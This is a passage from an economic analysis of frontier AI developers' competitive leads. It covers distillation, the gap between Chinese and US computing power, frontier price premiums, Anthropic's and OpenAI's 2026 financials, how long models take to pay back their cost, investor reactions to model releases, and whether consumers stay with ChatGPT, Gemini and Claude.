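The surest defence against distillation is not to release the model, but that also gives up the most revenue. As a compromise, a developer can sell access only to selected customers. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop offering its best models through an API, because too much of the business depends on it.

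Delaying a release for safety gives some of the same protection, because followers can't distill a model until they have access to it. If a developer spends six extra weeks on testing, it loses six weeks of sales, but followers who depend on the model's outputs also start six weeks later, so its lead over them needn't shrink. The delay doesn't hold back a rival that makes the same advance independently, so the developer's lead over that rival shrinks by the full six weeks.

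### Computing power

A follower with all the data it wants still needs computing power for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Both Chinese companies used more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently still had to find out for themselves what works, despite copying.

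In November 2026, Cottier and Bye compared the two countries' data centers in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit.

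Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, although the uncertainty in the estimate allows anything from 3% to 12%. The world's largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger is a little over two years behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

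Comparing single sites leaves out at least two other Chinese data centers of similar size, as well as the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented amount at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies rent about twelve times as much computing power as Horinger contains. They depend on foreign suppliers for this rented capacity.

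Chinese chipmakers can't replace that supply soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips should get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times now. Software for Chinese chips is also less reliable, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model.

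Shortages of computers affect sales as well as research. Within days of announcing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. A follower can match the leader's model and still lack the computers to serve the leader's customers. If the follower releases its model's weights, however, other companies can run the model on their own computers. Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

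## Prices and profits while a model is ahead

A developer whose model is better than everyone else's can charge more per token than its rivals, or charge the same and sell more. Prices, customers' spending and company accounts give some idea of how much extra profit this brings. Nobody can observe that profit directly, because no company knows what it would have earned with a slightly worse model.

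### Old capability and new capability

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen sharply. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023 (Dubach, *AI Models Are the New Rebar*). *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that by February 2025 Google was charging $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and that this model beats GPT-4 on most benchmarks. That is a 300-fold fall in under two years. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that models as good as the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper by the end of 2025. Three of the four economists work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to AI models. Epoch AI estimates that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task, according to IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up*.

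Cheaper chips and more efficient models explain part of the fall in prices. Competition among companies that run models for customers, mostly open-weight models, explains some of the rest. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 such companies in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. More than 20 sometimes offered the same open-weight model, and none of them could charge much more for it than the cost of the computing.

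The price of the best models has followed no such path. Dubach, Taboga and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) give these list prices for flagship models:

| Model | Released | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $3 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | $15 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 |
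| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 |

OpenAI almost tripled its price between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic then charged twice as much as OpenAI for Fable 5. In September, Anthropic still charged $10 for input and $50 for output for Fable 5.1, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The table leaves out the most expensive versions, such as o1-pro at $150.

Customers have mostly used falling prices to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, even though each level of capability got cheaper. Total bills can rise steeply. Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, after 5,000 engineers started using a coding tool that cost $500 to $2,000 per person per month.

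The price of a new AI capability can fall sharply within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, the flagship it had released eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the two models on the 23 benchmarks for which OpenAI published both scores. Luna scored higher on only 9, but those included 7 of the 10 that test professional work and long tasks. On recalling details from long documents, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. A customer who needed a coding agent could therefore switch to Luna and pay 80% less per token, but one who worked with long documents still had to pay for GPT-5.5.

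### The premium for a frontier model

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in July 2026. Running all the tests in the index cost $5,631 with Anthropic's Fable 5, 64% more than the $3,443 it cost with Sol. It cost $712 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which shortly before had been about five points behind the best closed model on the index. A buyer who wanted those extra points paid up to eight times as much.

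PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) argues that the price of a finished task matters more than the price of a token. A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which gives:

**Cost per completed task = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success**

PitchBook's typical task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. At July's prices, one attempt costs $1.20 with Fable 5 and about $0.14 with GLM-5.2. Even if Fable 5 never failed, GLM-5.2 would cost less per successful attempt as long as it succeeded more than 11% of the time. Token costs alone can't justify the premium on a task like this.

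The result changes if an employee has to check each attempt. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and costs $10, and Fable 5 succeeds 90% of the time and GLM-5.2 70%. A finished task then costs $12.44 with Fable 5 and $14.48 with GLM-5.2. These success rates are invented, but they show why a company might pay almost nine times as much per attempt for a modestly higher success rate. PitchBook adds that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, so extra attempts help less than the formula suggests.

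Spending records show that many companies pay for leading models. Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, can see what its American business customers spend on AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra took 69.5% of spending in October 2026, up from 67.7% in September. The average price per million tokens fell by 21% that month, while spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If prices fell by 21% at both companies, OpenAI processed about 29% more tokens and Anthropic about 27% more.

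In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Most of these businesses are venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services, and the averages could change considerably if a few of them switched models.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey of business spending on AI, found that open-weight models had 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. Closed models therefore had 81% of usage and 96% of spending, which implies that a token from a closed model cost, on average, five to six times as much as one from an open-weight model. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and in OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models.

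Nagle and Yue found nearly the same ratio in an earlier study of OpenRouter, which covered usage from May to September 2025. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones but had about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue. (The study's average prices, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, give a ratio of about eight.) Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones at release and usually caught up within 13 weeks, compared with 27 weeks a year earlier. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

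The 80% share is out of date. According to the venture investor Tunguz, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter in a 2026 count, and closed models had 30.9%. If closed models still cost six times as much, they would account for about 73% of the spending. Use of closed models has also kept growing. Taboga estimates that the four leading American developers processed 4.6 trillion tokens a week through OpenRouter in January 2026 and 13.2 trillion in July, even though their share fell from 62% to 23%. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of spending on running models, and its users are unusually willing to switch models.

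These figures compare closed models with open ones, or expensive models with cheaper ones, but none compares the leading model with a rival a few weeks behind. Ramp's frontier group includes models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which have taken turns in the lead, and both companies earn the premium at the same time. Much of the premium therefore goes to any developer near the front, whether or not it has the best model that month.

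Sales of a new model also overstate the developer's gain. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took demand mainly from older versions and had little effect on other companies' models. MIT FutureTech's workshop summary, *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, describes this as the usual pattern. Some customers who switched to the new versions might otherwise have left Anthropic, so the releases may still have protected revenue.

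A leader seems to have little reason to cut its price until a rival forces it to. In Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate, when one host of a model cut its price by 10%, its usage rose by slightly more than 10%. Its revenue hardly changed, but it had more tokens to process. Some of the new usage probably came from other hosts of the same model, so a developer that is the only seller of its model should expect a smaller increase. *State of AI* (2026) finds a much weaker relationship on OpenRouter, where models that cost 10% less had only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. But it compares different models, and the cheaper ones are often worse, so it doesn't show how much usage would change if a developer cut the price of a given model.

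### What Anthropic and OpenAI earned

Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026 covered the period up to June, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) report the main figures, which are unaudited. The first-quarter column below shows the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

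| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | not given | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' charitable donations, which came to $2.0 billion in the third quarter. Revenue and adjusted margin both exceed the earlier figures of $16.8 billion and 11%. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. That $94 billion is unrelated to whether Claude makes money.

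Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. It would have grown by $6.0 billion without contractual discounts and price reductions on new model versions, assuming customers had used Claude just as much at the higher prices. Nolan suggests that price cuts by competitors may have caused the lower prices.

Computing reduced the margin more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts for the same capacity. It would have spent some of that money on computing anyway. But a developer can't always foresee how popular a new model will be, and if it has to rent computers at short notice to meet demand, its extra sales bring in less profit than one would expect from its prices.

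OpenAI's finances are much worse, although its revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the growth to stronger demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures come from the *Wall Street Journal*, as reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. The third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay. The company has also cut prices on its latest models to attract business customers.

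Run-rate figures can make growth look more certain than it is. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion.

The two companies' best models had the same capability score in November, but their adjusted margins for the third quarter were 124 percentage points apart. One reason is that OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people for free. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that free users took up 40 to 50% of the computing OpenAI used to run its models in 2025.

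### Paying for a model before a better one replaces it

A developer pays most of the cost of a model before the first sale. If a better model comes out soon afterwards, the developer has little time to earn the money back.

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and brings in $750 million a week while it is ahead. Running it for customers takes 60% of that revenue, leaving a gross profit of $300 million a week. Seven weeks is the median time that models after GPT-4 spent at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

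| Time before a better model appears | Gross profit | Result after development cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion loss |
| 12 weeks | $3.6 billion | $0.6 billion profit |

The model breaks even after ten weeks. In practice it would keep selling, probably at a lower price. If the seven-week model earned another $50 million a week for 20 weeks, it would make a profit of $100 million.

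The lead itself is worth less than these totals. If a model level with its rivals would have earned $200 million a week, being ahead adds $100 million a week, or $0.7 billion over seven weeks and $1.2 billion over twelve. This calculation leaves out the development cost because the developer would have had to pay roughly the same to stay level.

Sevilla and colleagues tried the payback calculation on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship from August 7 to December 11, 2025. They had no separate accounts for the model, so they counted everything OpenAI sold during those 18 weeks:

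| OpenAI while GPT-5 was its flagship | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to run the models | $4 billion |
| Staff, apart from research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion |

Subtracting only computing costs from revenue leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of around 30%. Subtracting the other costs as well leaves almost nothing, even before Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20%. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, so the gross profit covered less than half of that spending. At the same rate, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn it all back. That is nearly as long as GPT-4 spent at the top of the index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

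Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the $5 billion figure is a rough choice. It leaves out research on earlier reasoning models that GPT-5 built on, but includes work that probably helped its successors. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have argued that each model pays for itself even while the company loses money. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* illustrates the argument with an example. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. Also in 2024, it spends $1 billion on the next model. That model earns $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on its successor. The company's annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million to $8 billion, although each model brings in twice what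 it cost to train.

The example compares training costs with revenue and leaves out the cost of running the model. At a gross margin of 40%, the first model earns $80 million, which doesn't cover the $100 million spent on training it. It would need a margin of at least 50% to break even. Menlo Ventures' estimate that AI brings in $1.70 of revenue for every dollar spent on training also leaves out running costs, and covering the training would take a margin of 59%. Some models may be that profitable. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of more than 70% for Claude Opus 4.7.

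Anthropic's recent accounts are stronger evidence for the executives' view. Its third-quarter operating costs of $17.5 billion covered everything, including research on unreleased models, and it still made a profit of about $2.5 billion on the adjusted measure. Since each generation costs more than the last, paying for the next models out of current sales is a harder test than the one GPT-5 failed. Anthropic has passed it for only two quarters, and in the third quarter only on the adjusted measure.

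### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

When a follower catches up, investors have to guess how much future profit the leaders will lose. In October 2026, Taboga compared how share prices changed around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, measuring from the close on the first day of each period to the close on the last. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares, so for those two he used futures on their expected share prices that trade on cryptocurrency exchanges.

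| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| OpenAI futures | not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | not available | −1.8% |

Taboga's explanation is that the two models had different economic implications. R1 seemed to show that developers could build a strong model with far less computing, which was bad news for Nvidia. Moonshot priced K3 close to other frontier models and did not claim similar savings. K3 mainly added another supplier, and the heaviest losses fell on Chinese companies that sold similar models and had few other businesses. Alibaba, which also develops models but has a large cloud and retail business, lost only 0.7%.

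Anthropic's futures fell by less than the Nasdaq 100, so investors apparently didn't think a near-equal model had destroyed much of the company's value. But few people trade these futures, so their prices may be unreliable.

Taboga says these are not estimates of cause and effect. An event study normally estimates how a share would have moved with the market and subtracts that, but he reports the raw changes. Companies were announcing earnings in both periods. In July 2026, chip shares were also falling generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. R1 came out on January 20, four days before its period begins. Taboga chose the dates from commentary on when prices had moved, which makes him more likely to find a large reaction.

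Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in spring 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so demand for chips didn't fall the way investors' reaction to R1 had implied it would.

### Commodity or premium product

Benedict Evans's view that models have become commodities is right about older capabilities. Once several companies can supply a capability, its price falls towards the cost of computing, and the developer that first offered it no longer earns a premium. Businesses still pay several times more for the newest models because they can do work that cheaper ones do badly. Both patterns can continue as long as developers keep releasing better models.

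Not all customers need the best model, which limits how much of the market will pay the premium. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, uses a pricing model to predict that low-value users will take the cheap open alternative and high-value users will stay with premium models. The premium seller's best response is to lower prices for the users in between, whom it might otherwise lose.

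Kharazian expects more demand for cheap, fast models as AI spreads beyond engineering. In October, customer-service teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. These teams may not need the most capable models. Spending by engineering teams, still 72% of the total, has fallen since the summer.

A developer that stopped improving its models would therefore lose the premium as rivals' models, or its own cheaper ones, caught up. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna caught up with GPT-5.5 on some of its work in eleven weeks. A developer whose next model is a few weeks late is much better off, because it can keep charging frontier prices as long as its current model does work that cheaper models can't.

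## First-mover advantage, brand and habit among consumers

The customers a developer wins during a lead are worth more if they stay after rivals have caught up. Business scholars have spent decades on the similar question of whether the first company to sell a new kind of product keeps its customers once others arrive. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identified three ways going first could help. The pioneer can build a technological lead through experience and patents. It can take scarce assets, such as supplies or good sites, before anyone else does. And its customers may stay because switching to a newcomer would take money, time or effort.

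Going first also has disadvantages. Followers can use what the pioneer paid to learn, and they enter when it is clearer which technology works and what people will buy. A major change in the technology can also give newcomers a way into the market, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt to it.

The pioneers in research on first-mover advantage often had a head start of years. A developer whose new model is a few weeks ahead has a much smaller advantage, because its customers already know the rival products.

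### How pioneers have fared

Most studies in the 1980s found that pioneers did well. In PIMS, a business database that many of these studies used, pioneers had an average market share of 29%. But 52% of the businesses in PIMS described themselves as pioneers, and the database left out companies that had failed. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) instead worked out who had sold each product first from articles and books, many of them written at the time. 3M, for example, started selling copying machines nine years before Xerox.

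In "Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?" (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that 47% of the pioneers of 36 products, from breakfast cereal to video recorders, had failed. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, or 19% excluding failures, and only 11% of them still led their markets. Among the 16 products launched after the Second World War, the median pioneer had led for five years.

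Early leaders, meaning the companies with the largest share when a market first grew quickly, did much better than pioneers. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% failed, their average market share was 28%, and more than half still led. Part of this follows from the definition, since a company must already have outsold its rivals to count as an early leader.

ChatGPT fits both descriptions. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues note in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (2026) that it introduced most consumers to AI assistants, and it was still ahead when the market began growing rapidly. The history of early leaders is therefore probably a better guide to OpenAI's prospects than the history of pioneers, and it is more encouraging. But ChatGPT is only four years old, so it hasn't led for as long as the median pioneer did.

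Later research was even less favorable to first movers. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes a 2003 study in which going first reduced long-run profits on average. Lieberman, whose work popularized the term "first-mover advantage", now says only that "being first is better in some circumstances".

In *Harvard Business Review* in 2005, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla tried to identify when moving first brings a lasting advantage. They developed the argument into a full model in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (Suarez and Lanzolla, 2007). They argue that the speed at which the technology and the market change matters most. An unsigned article from Zawya (2005) gives examples. Vacuum cleaner technology changed slowly and the market grew slowly, so Hoover had time to build a lasting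 position. The market for personal stereos grew very fast, but the technology hardly changed for a decade, and Sony still had about 48% of sales ten years after the first Walkman. When both change quickly, as they did for Netscape's web browser, the pioneer is highly vulnerable because it can't control the technology and often lacks the capacity to serve all the new customers.

In *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016) argued that market growth and abrupt changes in technology both erode a pioneer's advantage. They studied European mobile phone companies and, according to UCLA Anderson Review, found that 2G pioneers lost their advantage in both market share and profit when 3G arrived.

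AI assistants change as fast as anything in these studies. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and a new model usually overtakes the best one within a couple of months. On this theory, ChatGPT should be losing its lead. It has lost some market share but remains far ahead. OpenAI also had the best model for much of that time, which may explain the lead, so ChatGPT's success among consumers is weak evidence for the value of being first.

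### ChatGPT against its rivals

Cohen and colleagues used estimates from Sensor Tower, a market-research company, of how many people open each of seven AI apps on iPhones and Android phones. These are the figures for December 2025:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users on phones | 390 million | 60 million | 2.5 million |
| Share of daily users | 78.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Daily users as a share of monthly users | 43.5% | 17% | 19.5% |
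| App revenue per daily user, per year | $9 | $0.60 | $27.75 |

Grok, Copilot, DeepSeek and Perplexity together had about 9%. The study doesn't cover Meta AI, which Meta builds into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, but people who tap a button in a messaging app are hard to compare with people who open a separate app.

ChatGPT's share fell from 89% to about 79% over the study period, which began in May 2023, while its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. If it had kept 89% of the larger market, it would have had about 444 million.

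In the study, Claude earned three times as much revenue per daily user as ChatGPT, partly because Claude's subscribers open the app less often, so fewer of them count as daily users. The gap was smaller per monthly user, with Claude earning about $5.40 a year, ChatGPT about $3.80 and Gemini 11 cents.

The main figures for 2026 come from the companies themselves. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February and more than 1.2 billion by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Between those dates, ChatGPT approached a billion seven months later than OpenAI had planned, according to Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (2026). Growth then sped up again, with an increase of 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry. The totals are probably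 somewhat too high, because OpenAI has admitted that one person with several accounts or devices can count more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

Google reports Gemini's monthly users. The app had 650 million in October 2025 (Kanchwala, in *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever*) and 950 million in July 2026, and it passed a billion by August 11 (EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users*). ChatGPT's headline figure is weekly, and its monthly total must be higher because it also includes people who don't open the app every week. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is therefore wider than it appears from the headline numbers.

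The figure for Claude's tiny share is out of date. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 540% rise in visits to Claude, based on estimates from Similarweb, a company that sells web traffic data. ChatGPT's US traffic grew by 48% in the year to September, but from a far larger base (Jarboe, 2026, *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic*). *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a market that is both growing and fragmenting. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a June survey of 1,999 American users, found that the market is still concentrated.

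### What could hold a consumer

People usually try the best-known chatbot first. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses browsing records from American homes to show that most people who used another chatbot had tried ChatGPT before it. This brings OpenAI new users but doesn't stop them from leaving. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users. Of the 49 who had made Claude, Gemini, Grok or Mistral their main assistant, 40 had come from ChatGPT. Because most people started with ChatGPT, this doesn't mean that it is unusually easy to leave.

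Habit is harder to separate from satisfaction. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, over time. Habit could explain this, but so could improvements to ChatGPT over the same period. Cohen and colleagues call the ratio of daily to monthly users "stickiness", and take ChatGPT's 43.5% as a sign of habit. But the ratio only measures how often people use an app, and daily users can still switch to another.

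According to Similarweb, 45% of new Claude users were still using it six months after their first visit, up from 25%. Retention rose while Anthropic's models were often the best available, so the figures don't show how many users would stay if Claude fell behind for a while.

Many consumers can use several AI assistants, but estimates of how many do so vary widely. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey, only 17.6% of respondents had used just one assistant in the past six months. *Dream machine* (2026), however, repeats an estimate that fewer than 10% of ChatGPT users even visited a competitor for most of the year. The survey's respondents were unusually keen on technology, which probably explains much of the difference. Even if many people use several assistants, few pay for more than one; *Dream machine* puts the share at 9% of consumers.

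Stored information might do more to keep users from switching. An assistant that remembers someone's job, family and preferred writing style gives better answers than one that starts from nothing. Cohen and colleagues expect switching costs to rise as memories, past conversations and custom instructions accumulate, though they don't measure the effect.

Users can move much of that information to another assistant. OpenAI has let users download their ChatGPT conversations since April 2023. In October 2025, Anthropic began letting users import memories into Claude from ChatGPT or Gemini. The user asks the old assistant to write out what it has stored, then pastes the text into Claude. This works because such memories are mostly short notes in ordinary language, which any model can read. A long archive of conversations is less convenient to move, because the new assistant has to search it for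 what matters.

Tools for moving memories between AI assistants make switching easier only if people use them. Web-traffic figures don't show how many do, because they don't distinguish new Claude users who brought their old memories from those who started afresh. Someone who mostly asks unrelated questions may have little worth moving.

### Gemini and default placement

Google had lost the advantage of being first, but it already owned some of the scarce assets that Montgomery and Lieberman describe: Android, Search, Chrome and office software that many companies use. It has put Gemini into all of them. Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* reports that most of the app's growth came from its installation on Android phones. About one user in ten used an Apple device.

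Gemini passed a billion users without having the best model. At the time, Google still hadn't released Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June, and rivals had released stronger models, especially for writing code. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* calls the company's audience its main asset during this delay. If consumers cared a lot about having the most capable model, Gemini should at least have stopped growing.

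But a billion monthly users is a generous measure of success. Sensor Tower's figures for December 2025 imply that the Gemini phone app had about 350 million monthly users (60 million divided by 17%), although Google had already reported 650 million in October. Google's count covers use of the app across its whole ecosystem, which may explain the difference. Gemini's users also used it much less than ChatGPT's users used ChatGPT. *Dream machine* also reports higher daily use for ChatGPT, but with a smaller gap (36% against 21% for Gemini).

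Default placement has also failed elsewhere. Microsoft made Bing the default search engine in Windows, and in February 2023 it added a chatbot to Bing using OpenAI's technology. Jarboe reports that Bing's US traffic fell by 50% in the year to September 2026. Copilot, which Microsoft builds into Windows and Office, was among the four apps that shared 9% of phone use, though phone data probably understate the use of a product that people use mainly at work.

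Distribution can bring a late entrant huge numbers of occasional users, but by the end of 2025 it had not produced daily use to match ChatGPT's. ChatGPT then added about 300 million weekly users in 2026, even as Gemini grew. Google's placement of Gemini evidently didn't stop ChatGPT from growing, although it may be one reason ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users late.

### Whether a launch takes users from rivals

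Cohen and colleagues compared the 30 days before and after each of 15 launches by six AI companies between May 2023 and December 2025. The total number of daily users rose every time, by 13.7% on average, and total revenue rose by 12% on average, which suggests that new models don't simply pull consumers away from competitors. Downloads rose in only about half the cases.

A paper by four academics, hosted by the consultancy Charles River Associates, concludes that competition between AI assistants is not zero-sum, at least for now. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Claude's daily users doubled, but ChatGPT's user base grew as well. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Claude's user base also grew.

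The result is less surprising because the market was growing anyway. The study's totals imply a rise from about 137 million daily users to 499 million, or roughly 4% a month if the growth was steady. Growth after launches was well above that, but the market's overall growth was uneven. In the first quarter of 2025, ChatGPT alone gained an average of 1.2 million daily users each day. Any launch in that quarter would have coincided with rapid market growth, whether or not it contributed to it.

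Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation. Some launches' 30-day windows overlap, so the same growth counts towards more than one launch. News coverage and seasonal changes could also have brought people in. Their method has no comparison group, such as similar months without a launch or countries where the new model wasn't yet available.

User totals can also hide switching. Suppose ChatGPT gains 10 million newcomers in a month while 3 million of its users leave for Claude. ChatGPT still grows by 7 million, so Claude's launch appears to have taken no users from it. Adding up different apps' totals also overstates the size of the market, because a ChatGPT user who tries Claude and keeps both is counted twice. Measuring how many users a launch takes from rivals requires data on individuals over time.

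The study is good evidence against the stronger claim that a powerful new model draws most users away from rivals' apps within a month. Daniel McCarthy, one of its authors, told the Smith School (2026), where he teaches, that the pattern had since become more visible, even with a boycott of ChatGPT in February. While the market is expanding, a developer that delays a model probably loses more potential new users than existing ones. That would change once most people who want an assistant have one, because a rival could then grow only by taking users from other developers or by getting people to use two assistants.

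### What a free audience is worth

*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) says that over 98% of ChatGPT users don't pay for it. That proportion has since fallen. DoNews, citing Bloomberg, reports more than 100 million paying users in December, about 8% of weekly users. In February, OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers, or under 6%. The December figure may also include people whose employers pay.

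ChatGPT's two main consumer plans cost $8 and $20 a month. Its 100 million subscribers would bring in $9.6 billion a year if all were on the cheaper plan, and $24 billion if all were on the more expensive one. The other 1.1 billion users pay no subscription, and OpenAI has to pay for the computing they use.

Advertising could change that. Fry says ChatGPT now handles about 20% as many search-like queries as Google, counting each time a question sets off a web search. Google earned more than $260 billion from advertising in 2024. If ChatGPT's queries earned money at the same rate, they would bring in around $52 billion a year. That is far too high for a forecast, because Google's total includes YouTube and advertising on other companies' websites, and because Google has spent more than two decades building its advertising business, while OpenAI only began testing advertisements in early 2026.

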